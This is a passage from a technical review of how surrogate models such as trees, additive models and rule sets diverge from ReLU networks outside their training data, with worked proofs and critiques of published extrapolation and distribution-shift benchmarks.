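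A tree with only four leaves for the whole range from 0 to 30 fits the original data worse. Its first leaf covers 0 to 7.5 and predicts 4.683, and $R^2$ between 0 and 3 drops from 0.93 to about $-4.5$.

In general, a constant can stay within $D$ of a line with slope $\beta$ only over a stretch of length $2D/|\beta|$. Copying the line over a distance $R$ therefore takes at least

$$\frac{|\beta| R}{2D}$$

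leaves. For a slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 5,000 leaves for every 1,000 units, too many for anyone to read. With several features, the tree would need such a supply of leaves in every direction that matters.

### Additive surrogates with linear tails

An additive surrogate whose shape functions continue in straight lines can avoid this problem when there is one feature. With several features, it needs the right slope in every direction but has only two slopes per feature to adjust. Its asymptotic slope in direction $v$, $g_0(v)$, is the sum of $a_j v_j$ over the features that increase along $v$ and $c_j v_j$ over those that decrease, where $a_j$ and $c_j$ are again the slopes of the shape function $h_j$ far to the right and far to the left.

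The gap along a ray grows without limit exactly when $f_0(v) \ne g_0(v)$. Moving along one feature at a time determines all the $a_j$ and $c_j$, so there is no freedom left for the other directions. Let $e_j$ be the direction in which only feature $j$ increases, by 1 per unit of $t$. An additive surrogate without pair terms can match the network's slope everywhere only if

$$f_0(v) = \sum_j f_0(v_j e_j) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

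If this condition holds and the slopes match, the gap is bounded over the whole input space, because $f_0$ and $g_0$ are the same function and the network and surrogate each stay within a constant of it. With 20 features, 40 forward passes through the bias-free network give all the slopes along single features, and further passes in random directions can reveal a mismatch.

The network $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ violates the condition. Its slope is 1 when either feature increases alone and 0 when either decreases alone. To match the network in these four directions, a surrogate needs $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 0$. In the direction $(1, -1)$, the surrogate's slope is then $1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot (-1) = 1$, while the network's is $\max(0, 1 - 1) = 0$.

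An ordinary fit can produce just this surrogate. If the training inputs are spread evenly over the square where both features lie between $-1$ and 1, the best additive approximation is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \frac{(1 + x_1)^2}{4} + \frac{(1 + x_2)^2}{4} - \frac{1}{3},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.8. Each curve has slope 1 at its right edge and slope 0 at its left edge. If the curves continue in straight lines from there, the surrogate matches all four directions along single features. Starting at the origin and changing one feature alone, the gap outside the square stays at $1/12$. Along $(t, -t)$, the surrogate predicts $t - 1/3$ while the network stays at 0, so at $t = 10$ the gap is already about 9.7.

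Other slopes spread the error differently. Setting each right-hand slope to 0.75 and each left-hand slope to 0.25 reduces the worst mismatch in the diagonal directions.

| Direction | Network | Surrogate that matches single features | Surrogate with slopes 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
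| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every additive surrogate without pair terms has a mismatch of at least 0.5 in at least one diagonal direction. Suppose that every mismatch is at most $\delta$. Then $a_1 + a_2 \ge 2 - \delta$ and $c_1 + c_2 \le \delta$. The surrogate's slopes along $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ add up to $(a_1 + a_2) - (c_1 + c_2)$, which is at least $2 - 2\delta$. The network's slope is 0 in both directions, so this sum is at most $2\delta$. Therefore $2 - 2\delta \le 2\delta$, which gives $\delta \ge 0.5$.

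Adding piecewise constant pair terms, like those of an EBM, would improve the fit on the square but leave the slopes unchanged. The surrogate needs a pair term that keeps growing, such as $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$.

### Class labels

Along any ray, both models change their predicted class only finitely many times. Beyond the last change, they either agree forever or disagree forever.

In the worked example, suppose that class A means an output above 2. Beyond $x = 3$, the network's output is above 4 and the tree predicts 3.625, so both choose class A at every distance, although their outputs diverge. If class A means an output above 3.8, the network assigns it to every $x$ above 2.8, while the tree never predicts a value that high. The labels agree on 93% of the training range and on no input beyond it. (A tree fitted directly to the labels would split at 2.8 and agree everywhere.)

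When the network has one score per class, its bias-free version returns one slope per class, and far enough along a ray the network predicts the class with the largest slope, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. The tree predicts the class of the leaf that the ray eventually stays in. Comparing these two predictions over many random directions estimates how often the models will agree far from the data, without any test inputs there.

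This share can be much lower than the agreement on the data. Suppose a network predicts class A when $x_1 > x_2$ and class B otherwise, and the training inputs are spread evenly over the same square as before. A tree that divides the square into a 50-by-50 grid can be wrong only in the 50 diagonal cells. It mislabels half of each, so it agrees with the network on 99% of the data.

Once both features have left their ranges, however, the tree's prediction depends only on whether each feature has increased or decreased. If both increase, the input ends up in the top right cell, which has one class. The network predicts class A if $x_1$ increases faster and class B if $x_2$ does, so the tree disagrees with it in half of these directions. The same happens when both features decrease. In total, the two models disagree forever in one quarter of all directions, and a finer grid would not change this.

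Rashid and colleagues describe a type of network for which permanent disagreement with a tree could be typical. They add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The score for this class is a positively weighted sum of the squared values in the last hidden layer, whereas the ordinary classes' scores are linear in those values. They prove that along almost every ray from the origin, the network ends up predicting the extra class.

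The theorem assumes that no two values in the last hidden layer change at the same rate, which fails whenever two units are inactive. But the proof still works as long as at least one value keeps growing. A tree fitted to such a network on ordinary training data would be trained on few or no rows with the extra class. If the tree has no leaf for that class, it disagrees with the network far along all these rays.

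Rashid and colleagues prove that if the softmax probability of a class tends to 1 along a ray, the score of that class exceeds every other score by an amount that grows without limit, even though the gap between the probabilities stays bounded. A tree trained to copy these score differences therefore diverges from the network along that ray, whatever the network's architecture.

### Directions in which the slope is zero

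The slope can be zero over a wide range of directions or only in exceptional ones. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, it is zero in every direction with $v_1 + v_2 \le 0$, which is half of all directions. The gap between a tree and this network stays bounded along each ray in these directions.

For the network of Ebrahim and colleagues, such directions appear to be rare. They tried 250,000 random directions and found a positive slope in every one. A deliberate search then found a direction with a slope of $-0.281$, whose signs alternate from cell to cell like a checkerboard. Because the slope varies continuously with the direction, it must pass through zero somewhere between this direction and the others. A tree fitted to this network would diverge from it in almost any random direction, but only slowly where the slope is close to zero. At a slope of 0.001, the gap grows by 1 for every 1,000 units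 of distance.

One network on one scoring task cannot show how common zero slopes are in general. For any particular network, a bias-free forward pass gives the slopes directly.

### Near the edge and inside the range

The proof concerns large distances, and the gap between surrogate and network may be too small to matter just outside the data. If the network is linear across the tree's last leaf, of width $w$, the gap at the edge of the data is $|\beta| w / 2$. In the worked example, the gap stays below 1 until $x = 3.625$.

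The gap can shrink at first. Suppose a rule list copies the worked example and its default, which applies above 3, predicts 5. The gap is 1 just beyond $x = 3$, falls to 0 at $x = 4$, where a single test would suggest a perfect copy, and then grows without limit.

The asymptotic slope $\beta$ describes only the far end of a ray and can differ greatly from the slopes inside the training range. The worked network has slope 2 between 0 and 1 but an asymptotic slope of 1 to the right. So a surrogate may or may not fail on new combinations of ordinary values, whether $\beta$ is zero or large.

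### Divergence and correctness

A growing gap shows that at least one of the two models is increasingly wrong, but not which one. If the true response in the worked example continues as $x + 1$, the network is right everywhere beyond the data. If it instead stays at 4 from $x = 3$ onwards, the tree has a constant error of 0.375 while the network's error grows without limit.

Which model is more accurate can also depend on the distance from the training data. Suppose the true function is $\sqrt{x}$ and the data end at $x = 1$. Beyond that point, the network continues along the tangent at $x = 1$, and a very fine tree keeps predicting the edge value of 1.

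| $x$ | True value | Network | Tree | Network's error | Tree's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The network is more accurate than the tree up to $x = 9$ and less accurate beyond it. But the tree becomes a steadily worse approximation of the network as $x$ increases, with a gap between them of 1.5 at $x = 4$, 4 at $x = 9$ and 12 at $x = 25$.

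## Experiments comparing trees and networks beyond the training range

Ziomek and colleagues compared a boosted-tree model with a plain ReLU network on unusually large proteins, outside the training range. They used a public data set of 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The target is a root mean square deviation between atomic positions, a measure of how similar structures are. They trained both models on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, then tested them on the other 10% and on every larger protein.

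The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the boosted trees came from the XGBoost library. The table gives the average $R^2$ over ten random seeds, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU network | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Networks with layer normalisation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.50 |

All the models learned from the true target, so the scores measure accuracy, not fidelity to a network. The intervals for the standard network and XGBoost overlap on the larger proteins, so the benchmark doesn't establish which is more accurate there.

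XGBoost's predictions for the large proteins were not constant, because its $R^2$ was 0.27 and a constant prediction cannot have a positive $R^2$. Proteins above 20,000 square angstroms all fall on the same side of every surface-area split, but splits on the other eight features can still place them in different leaves.

The standard network made more extreme predictions than the networks with layer normalisation, whose outputs are bounded, and its error grew fastest with surface area. XGBoost's outputs are bounded too, but it scored lowest, so boundedness alone does not explain the advantage of layer normalisation. A network with layer normalisation can keep responding to surface area for some distance past the cutoff before it levels off, which may be closer to how the target behaves.

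### Similar errors and different predictions

Two models with similar errors can make very different predictions. If we measure everything in units of the target's standard deviation on the large proteins, a model's root mean square error is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. This gives 0.83 for the standard network and 0.85 for XGBoost. The root mean square difference between their predictions can then lie anywhere in the range

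$$0.85 - 0.83 = 0.02 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.85 + 0.83 = 1.68.$$

The difference would be at the lower end only if the models made nearly the same error on every protein, and at the upper end only if they erred in opposite directions. If their errors were uncorrelated, the difference would be $\sqrt{0.69 + 0.73} \approx 1.19$, more than the target's own standard deviation. Ziomek and colleagues do not report how closely the two models agreed, so we can't tell from their scores whether a tree would have been a good copy of the network on large proteins.

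### Forests on targets that keep rising

Earlier studies of random forests show more clearly that forests predict a constant beyond the training range, although they did not include networks. Zhang and colleagues simulated a response that contained the term $10Z$, along with ten other features and noise. $Z$ ranged from 0 to 0.8 in the training data and from 0 to 1 in the test data. The forest's errors became large once $Z$ passed 0.8. At $Z = 1$, a forest that keeps its prediction from $Z = 0.8$ is too low by $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ units.

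They then built the regression-enhanced random forest, which first fits a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero, and then fits a forest to the lasso's residuals. The prediction is the sum of the two parts, so it can keep changing along a line outside the data even after the forest's part becomes constant.

Zhang and colleagues compared the lasso, the forest and the combined model on linear and partly nonlinear functions, with 1,000 simulated data sets per scenario. In the extrapolation scenarios, one feature mostly took values below 0.6 in training and above 0.6 in testing. With 1,000 training rows, the largest training value of that feature is typically about 0.75, and about three quarters of the test rows exceed it. The combined model had lower errors than the forest in every scenario, and the difference was much larger under extrapolation. The lasso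 did slightly better than the combined model when the true function was linear, and worse otherwise.

All of these functions keep rising with the shifted feature, which favours a model with a linear part. In a less artificial case, Zhang and colleagues trained models on data from past years and predicted Iowa counties' corn yields for the next year. For 2015, the forest's root mean square error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of ordinary linear regression.

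The study offers two explanations. Some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. Yields have also risen over time with better seed and technology, and a forest cannot predict a yield above the highest in its training data. The weather explanation fits the linear model's advantage more easily, because the study describes only weather and soil predictors. Without a predictor for the year, the linear model had no direct way to continue a technological trend either.

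A forest's prediction can become constant in a feature well before the edge of the training range. Ulmer-Moll, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation*, trained a forest to predict a planet's radius from its mass, its temperature and five properties of its orbit and star. On held-out planets, its $R^2$ was 0.87. For the planet TOI-163 b, they varied the star's temperature and kept everything else fixed. The predicted radius was constant below 4,500 kelvin, although the training data included stars as cool as 2,560 kelvin. For another planet, GJ 357 b, the prediction was constant when the star's mass was above 1.6 solar masses, although the training data reached 2.8.

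With the other features fixed, the last threshold that can change a forest's prediction may lie far inside the feature's training range. A surrogate forest could therefore diverge, by a bounded amount, from a network whose output still changes with the star's temperature between 4,500 and 2,560 kelvin, even though every feature is within its training range.

### When the constant is the better guess

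Whether a constant or a line predicts the target better depends on how much of the trend at the edge of the data continues. Suppose that a tree and a network both predict the correct value at the edge. At a distance $s$ beyond it, the target has changed by $r(s)$, the tree's prediction has not changed, and the network's has changed by $\beta s$, with $\beta > 0$. The tree's error is $|r(s)|$ and the network's is $|r(s) - \beta s|$. Squaring and comparing them shows that the tree is closer exactly when

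$$r(s) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta s.$$

The constant is therefore the better guess wherever the target has risen less than half as much as the line predicts, or has fallen. If the target keeps its slope or becomes steeper, the line is better at every distance.

Like the square root in the earlier example, targets that saturate favour the line at first and the constant later. Suppose the target has slope 1 at the edge and another 10 units left to rise, with

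$$r(s) = 10\,\big(1 - e^{-s/10}\big).$$

At $s = 10$ the target has risen by 6.3, so the constant is wrong by 6.3 and the line by 3.7. The two errors are equal at about $s = 15.9$. At $s = 30$ the constant is wrong by 9.5 and the line by 20.5.

For a whole test set with one feature, the constant has the lower mean squared error when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,r(s)]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} < \frac{\beta}{2}.$$

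The left side is the slope of the straight line through the edge value that best fits the test data. Two studies of the same target can therefore rank a tree and a network differently just because the studies use test inputs at different distances from the edge.

Tests very close to the training range tend to favour linear extrapolation, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. *Machine Learning vs Deep Learning* (2024) tested several models on values of a single feature between 0.7 and 1.0, beyond the training data. It reports that a deep network's errors rose by less than 0.1, while the other models did much worse, and takes this as evidence that the network had captured the process behind the data. But one of the network's errors rose twelvefold, from 0.0043 to 0.053, over a distance of only 0.3.

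A linear model can also be useful when the goal is to find record-breaking values. *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024) compared ridge regression, a penalised linear model, with XGBoost on noisy data from $y = 2x$, with test values above all the training values. The superconductor search then used ridge regression because the training values do not limit its predictions, as they would a forest's. According to the paper, this advantage depends on a linear relationship between the features and the target.

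### Weather in unfamiliar climates

In the Yandex Shifts weather task, a 2021 forecasting competition, participants trained models on data from tropical, dry and mild climates to predict temperature. The 123 input features included weather station measurements and the output of three forecasting systems. The final test combined later data from snowy and polar climates with more data from the familiar ones. The task seems at first to favour networks because they extrapolate better.

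*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes the winning entry, which averaged 20 deep networks. It scored 1.141, compared with 1.335 for the organisers' ensemble of ten CatBoost boosted-tree models. Lower is better on this measure, which combines squared error with how well a model's stated uncertainty identifies its worst predictions. Bondarenko gives two main reasons for the result: trees cannot extrapolate, and they choose their splits greedily, one at a time.

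The scores of the individual entries are evidence against the extrapolation argument. The winning version replaced each input value with the number of its quantile bin. An air pressure lower than any in the training data falls into the lowest bin, so the networks receive the same number for it as for the lowest training values. Their predictions therefore become constant beyond the training data, as a tree's do.

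Bondarenko's second-placed entry left out the binning, so its networks received values beyond the training range. It scored 1.142, almost the same as the winner, so the shape of the networks' tails had little to do with their advantage of about 0.19 over CatBoost.

The comparison with trees is also uneven. CatBoost was the organisers' baseline and finished 55th of 73 entries, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well boosted trees could have done with the same effort. The final score averages over familiar and unfamiliar climates, so it can hide how the models did on the polar data alone.

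### Answers above every training answer

Test targets can exceed every training target even when the inputs stay within the training range. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 tables built from mathematical word problems, 100 at school level and 14 from a competition. The numbers in each problem vary from row to row, and a program computes the answer. To test extrapolation, the authors held out the 20% of rows in each table with the largest answers.

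One of their illustrations is a pricing rule, $p(1 - d)(1 + t)$, with price $p$, discount $d$ and tax rate $t$. A price of 200 with a 5% discount and 10% tax gives a total of 209. If this row is held out, each of its three values can still occur in training rows with lower totals. For example, the same price and tax with a 25% discount give 165. Only the combination of values in the held-out row is then new.

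The main results use 102 training rows and 26 test rows for each of the 100 school-level tables. Here, 96% of the test answers are higher than every training answer, but in 82% of the test rows every original input is within its training range. The table gives the median $R^2$ on the test rows for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Median $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | −5.22 |
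| RealMLP | neural network | −4.35 |
| Random forest | averaged trees | −4.30 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | −4.06 |
| Largest training answer | constant | −1.67 |
| TabM | ensemble of neural networks | −1.18 |
| Linear regression | linear | −0.76 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | pretrained transformer | 0.76 |

When every test answer exceeds the largest training answer, that largest answer is the best prediction a forest can make. The forest's much lower score shows that it usually predicted well below that value. A forest cannot exceed the largest training answer, but boosted trees can, as in the example with Fiji and Peru, although Cheng and colleagues state that none of their tree ensembles can. The boosted trees' poor scores are therefore an experimental result that their architecture does not guarantee.

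RealMLP did no better than the trees. Most test rows fall within the training range of every column, so this result is weak evidence about how a network extrapolates linearly and better evidence about how well it learns a rule from 102 rows. The tables averaged about 45 columns, many of them derived, such as whether a number is even. The linear regression had an easier task because it used only the original inputs.

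On the 14 tables whose rule is exactly linear, linear regression returned the correct rounded answer for every test row. RealMLP did so for 0.5% of rows and TabM for 1.6%. A ReLU network can represent a linear rule but needs suitable data to learn it, as the experiments of Xu and colleagues on linear targets also illustrated. More data helped TabM, whose median $R^2$ became positive when the tables had 512 rows and reached 0.455 with 2,048. A forest could not improve in this way because its predictions are capped.

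TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic tables. It predicts from a new table's training rows without further training. It was the only one of the nine tabular learning methods with a positive median, but it gave the exact rounded answer for only 7.8% of test rows. Its predictions followed the trend but didn't reproduce the rule, so a surrogate that recovered the rule would not be a faithful copy of TabPFN.

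### Held-out clusters, groups and periods

In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) held out whole clusters of similar rows from nine scientific data sets. The targets included the melting temperature of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weight of fish. They compared a random forest and a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units against a linear regression on a single feature. To choose that feature for each split, they generated 500,000 candidates by multiplying powers and logarithms of the original features, and kept the one that correlated best with the target on separate validation data.

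The error measure is again $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. On random splits, the median error was 0.33 for the forest and network together and 0.67 for the linear model. On held-out clusters, the medians were 0.77 and 0.81. The linear model was more accurate in 13% of the random splits and about 40% of the cluster splits. It was almost always more accurate for fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, where the engineered feature had a nearly linear relationship with the target.

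These results support trying a simple model that extrapolates linearly when the right transformation of the features makes the target nearly linear. They don't show whether the forest or the network extrapolated better, because the headline figures combine the two. The linear model also had an advantage, because Muckley and colleagues chose its feature using target values from clusters outside the training data, which they didn't use for the other two models. A held-out cluster can lie between the training clusters, so some of the tests probably measured interpolation within the training range.

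*Beyond IID* (2026), the largest recent comparison, has the same limitation. Its benchmark splits each of 142 tabular data sets randomly, by time or by group, whichever best matches the real application. A temporal split tests on later rows, and a grouped split tests on hospitals, customers or other groups absent from training. The benchmark compares 11 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained models such as TabPFN. Tuned trees and networks still led on grouped data and on data sets with more than 100,000 rows. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they developed models tested in the benchmark.

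Data from a later date or a new hospital may still have every feature within its training range. In a temporal split, the test dates fall outside the training range, but the benchmark converts dates into features such as the weekday and repeating calendar patterns, which stay within fixed limits. Its rankings therefore measure accuracy under realistic change and can't isolate the effect of constant or linear extrapolation.

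*Beyond IID* compared how models rank under random and grouped splits on two grouped data sets. The rank correlations were only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a model that looks best on randomly held-out rows may not be best on new groups.

### Splitting on one feature

Splitting the data at a threshold on one feature, as in the protein benchmark, guarantees that this feature is beyond its training range in every test row. It also lets researchers plot the error against the distance from the threshold, which is more informative than a single average.

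Large proteins probably differ from small ones in more than surface area, and the network's asymptotic slope depends on all the features that change. The result applies to the combinations of feature changes found in real large proteins, and it may not hold for a protein in which only surface area increases.

The exoplanet study, by contrast, changes only the star's temperature. This shows clearly how the forest responds to that feature, but it creates stars that could not exist, since a cooler star of the same radius must also be less luminous. A real planet around a cool star differs in several features, and some of these could still change the forest's prediction.

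Splitting the data at a high threshold also leaves the low end of the range untested. In the running example, the tree would appear to diverge from the network in tests above the training data but not in tests below it.

Splitting on the target is a different experiment, and with noisy data it can make even a perfect model look biased. Suppose $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables, and the test set contains only rows with $y > 2$. Selecting high values of $y$ also selects high values of the noise, so the correct prediction, $x$, is below $y$ by 1.32 on average in these rows.

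Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem because their answers contain no noise. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of split on a data set of concrete mixtures. In one experiment, they trained on mixtures with a compressive strength above 25 and tested on weaker ones, so a forest had to overestimate the strength of every test mixture. In the other, they trained on mixtures with a cement-to-water ratio below 2 and tested on those with higher ratios. The combined model was much more accurate than the forest in both experiments, but only the ratio split tests prediction beyond the training range of a known input.

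## Measured fidelity of surrogates under distribution shift

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured how well surrogates keep their fidelity on a new population. They used court records of 31,000 defendants from two US states, school records of 19,000 students from two districts, and hospital records of 22,000 patients from two Californian counties. A five-layer network predicted whether a defendant would commit a new crime while on bail, whether a student would graduate on time, or whether a patient had diabetes. They fitted surrogates to the network on data from one state, district or county and measured label agreement on both that group and the other.

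The surrogate MUSE is a two-level set of if-then rules for the whole network. LIME and SHAP each explain a single prediction by fitting a linear model around one input. To make them surrogates for the whole network, Lakkaraju and colleagues picked several representative inputs and gave every other input the linear model of its nearest representative. Their own method, ROPE, fits a logistic regression or a rule set, either one for all the data or one per cluster of similar rows.

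The table gives the fidelity on the original group, followed by the fidelity on the new group.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
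| ROPE, a logistic regression per cluster | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, a rule set per cluster | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

Fidelity fell by 21 to 23% of its starting value for MUSE, 12 to 19% for LIME and SHAP, and 0 to 7% for the ROPE surrogates.

A small drop in fidelity does not always mean that a surrogate copies the network well. The fidelity of ROPE's single logistic regression fell by only 3% on the bail data, but in the new state it agreed with the network on just 59% of defendants, the same as MUSE. On the school data its fidelity did not fall, but it was only 0.57, close to the 0.5 that random guessing would give with two classes. The rule sets fitted per cluster are better evidence for the method, because they had higher fidelity than MUSE before the shift on all three data sets and were 17 to 20 percentage points ahead of it on the new groups.

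### A worst-case objective

Lakkaraju and colleagues motivate ROPE with an example in which two features always have the same value in the training data. The network predicts class 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate predicts class 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$. The surrogate has perfect fidelity on this data, although it uses the wrong feature. If the features become independent in new data, the two models agree only by chance.

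How quickly fidelity falls depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the features. If both are normally distributed around 0, the share of inputs on which they have the same sign is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Fidelity therefore falls from 1 at $\rho = 1$ to 0.86 at $\rho = 0.9$, 0.67 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $\rho = 0$. Each feature's distribution can stay the same as $\rho$ changes, so constant or linear tails do not cause this loss.

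ROPE tries to avoid such surrogates by fitting them to the worst of many shifted versions of the data. With $f$ for the network and $g$ for the surrogate, the objective is

$$\min_{g}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell\big(g(x + \delta), f(x + \delta)\big)\big].$$

The shift $\delta$ moves every input by the same amount. The set $\Delta$ limits the shift of each feature to $\delta_{\max}$ and the sum of the absolute shifts to $s_0$, which favours shifts in a few features at a time. Because the worst common shift is hard to find, ROPE minimises an upper bound in which each input has its own worst shift:

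$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(g(x + \delta), f(x + \delta)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the two identical features are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and the absolute shifts may total at most 0.5. Raising $x_1$ by 0.5 makes the models disagree wherever $x_2$ lies between $-0.5$ and 0, which is 25% of the inputs. If each input has its own shift, the models can disagree on every input between $-0.5$ and 0.5, so the upper bound is 50%. A surrogate that uses $x_2$ has 0% disagreement in both versions, so either objective selects the right feature.

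For logistic regressions, ROPE estimates the worst shift for each input from the gradient of the loss, then updates the surrogate on the shifted input. Rule sets have no gradient, so ROPE samples possible shifts instead. As a further approximation, it runs the network on the shifted inputs but checks only the original input to see whether a rule applies. This gives the objective a structure for which a standard search algorithm has a performance guarantee.

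With this approximation, the rule version no longer favours the right feature in the motivating example. Since $x_1 = x_2$ at every original input, the conditions $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0$ cover the same inputs and receive the same score. The rule version penalises rules that cover inputs where a small shift changes the network's label, so it favours rules that stay away from the network's decision boundary. That may be why ROPE's rule sets retained their fidelity on the new groups, but it differs from the robustness in the example, which depends on choosing the right feature.

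The full objective provides a guarantee for numerical outputs. If the upper bound is at most $\epsilon$, with absolute error as the loss, then when one feature changes by a permitted amount, the resulting changes in the two models' outputs differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. The guarantee only covers changes up to $\delta_{\max}$, so a rule set could satisfy it up to two units beyond the data and still diverge without limit from a ReLU network farther out.

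### Why MUSE lost fidelity

Rule form alone cannot explain MUSE's large drops in fidelity. MUSE predicts a constant class far from the data, as trees and rule lists do, but so do ROPE's rule sets, which lost only 3 to 7%. Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute MUSE's drops to the fitting data, since MUSE relies entirely on the training rows, whereas LIME and SHAP also query the network on altered inputs.

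The appendix supports this explanation with results for other black boxes. MUSE also lost fidelity to a forest and an ensemble of boosted trees, even though both have constant tails, as MUSE does.

| Black box | Fall in MUSE's fidelity: bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 21% | 23% | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Random forest | 19% | 15% | 14% |
| Support vector machine | 25% | 23% | 21% |

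Most of the drop in fidelity thus occurs without any mismatch between constant and linear extrapolation. Fidelity fell 2 to 9 percentage points more for the network than for the tree ensembles. This difference may be partly due to the mismatch, but the network's decision boundary may also have been harder to copy with rules.

In another experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a rule set as the black box on one group of defendants and fitted the surrogates on the other. A surrogate of the same form could have copied the black box perfectly, but MUSE recovered an average of 4.4 of the original rules, and ROPE's single rule set recovered 6.2. The choice of fitting data and objective evidently matters even when the surrogate and the black box belong to the same model family.

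Fidelity can also drop this much when familiar inputs become more or less frequent. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of one type of defendant and 50% of another. If the first type makes up 62.5% of the original group, overall fidelity is 0.75. If its share in the new state is 22.5%, fidelity falls to 0.59, the same fall as for MUSE on the bail data. That is a large change in the mix of defendants, but no individual needs to have an unusual age or criminal record.

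The comparison is also weak because the higher scores come from the rows on which Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted the surrogates, and the lower scores from the other group. Without a held-out sample from the original group, the drop combines the effect of the new population with ordinary overfitting. A short rule set fitted to thousands of rows shouldn't overfit much, but the network may behave differently on rows it has memorised.

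The study also does not report the share of new rows with a feature outside its training range, or the network's activation function. Its results are direct evidence that surrogates can lose fidelity when applied to a different real population, but only weak evidence about extrapolation along a ray.

### A linear surrogate in two income tails

Eshbaugh's split separates extrapolation more clearly. The network, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, predicted the median house value of Californian neighbourhoods from eight features, including median income. On an ordinary split, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.695 (standard deviation 0.002 over five runs). In the extrapolation test, Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate on the middle 80% of incomes. Its $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 in that range and in the high-income tail, but 0.289 in the low-income tail.

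The paper does not state whether the tail scores belong to the surrogate fitted on the middle range or to new surrogates fitted in each tail. The difference matters for how to read them:

- If Eshbaugh kept the original surrogate, the scores measure extrapolation. A linear surrogate has the same slope at both ends of a feature, while a ReLU network can have two different ones. A good match at the top and a poor match at the bottom would then be unsurprising.
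- If he refitted the surrogate in each tail, the scores measure how nearly linear the network is within that tail. A score of 0.289 would then mean that no straight-line model fits the network well among low-income neighbourhoods, and it would not measure extrapolation at all.

All three scores are positive, so they are compatible with both readings. A negative $R^2$ would have meant that the surrogate was carried over from the middle, because a least-squares fit cannot have a negative $R^2$ on the data it was fitted to.

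Even on the first reading, the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the surrogate was farther from the network, because $R^2$ also depends on how much the network's output varies. The mean squared gap is 35% of the network's output variance in the middle range and 71% in the low tail. The surrogate is therefore closer to the network in the low tail if the output variance there is less than about half that in the middle range.

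The width of a tail affects its variance. Suppose that a network's output rises by 1 per unit of a single feature, and that the surrogate is exactly 0.5 too low everywhere. Over a stretch of length $L$ with evenly spread inputs, the variance is $L^2/12$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.5^2}{L^2/12} = 1 - \frac{3}{L^2}.$$

This is 0.81 for a stretch of length 4 and 0.25 for a stretch of length 2, although the gap is the same at every point. Incomes cannot fall below zero but have a long upper tail, so the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods usually spans a much narrower range of incomes than the richest tenth. The narrower range could account for some of the difference between 0.65 and 0.289. The root mean square gap in dollars would show whether the surrogate was actually less accurate in the poorest tenth.

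Both models in this test continue linearly outside the training data, so the result is not evidence about trees or rule lists. The high tail is of most interest because, if Eshbaugh reused the same surrogate there, a surrogate with a linear tail kept its fidelity beyond the training range of an important feature.

### The prediction shift that a tree leaves unexplained

A bank whose network approves more loans this year than last might want to know which changes among the applicants caused the increase. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) answers this kind of question with a surrogate tree. The paper measures how much of the change in a network's average prediction the tree accounts for, which depends on how the network behaves within each leaf.

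Let $P(l)$ and $Q(l)$ be the shares of old and new inputs that reach leaf $l$, and let $m_P(l)$ and $m_Q(l)$ be the network's average outputs on those inputs. The change in its average prediction is

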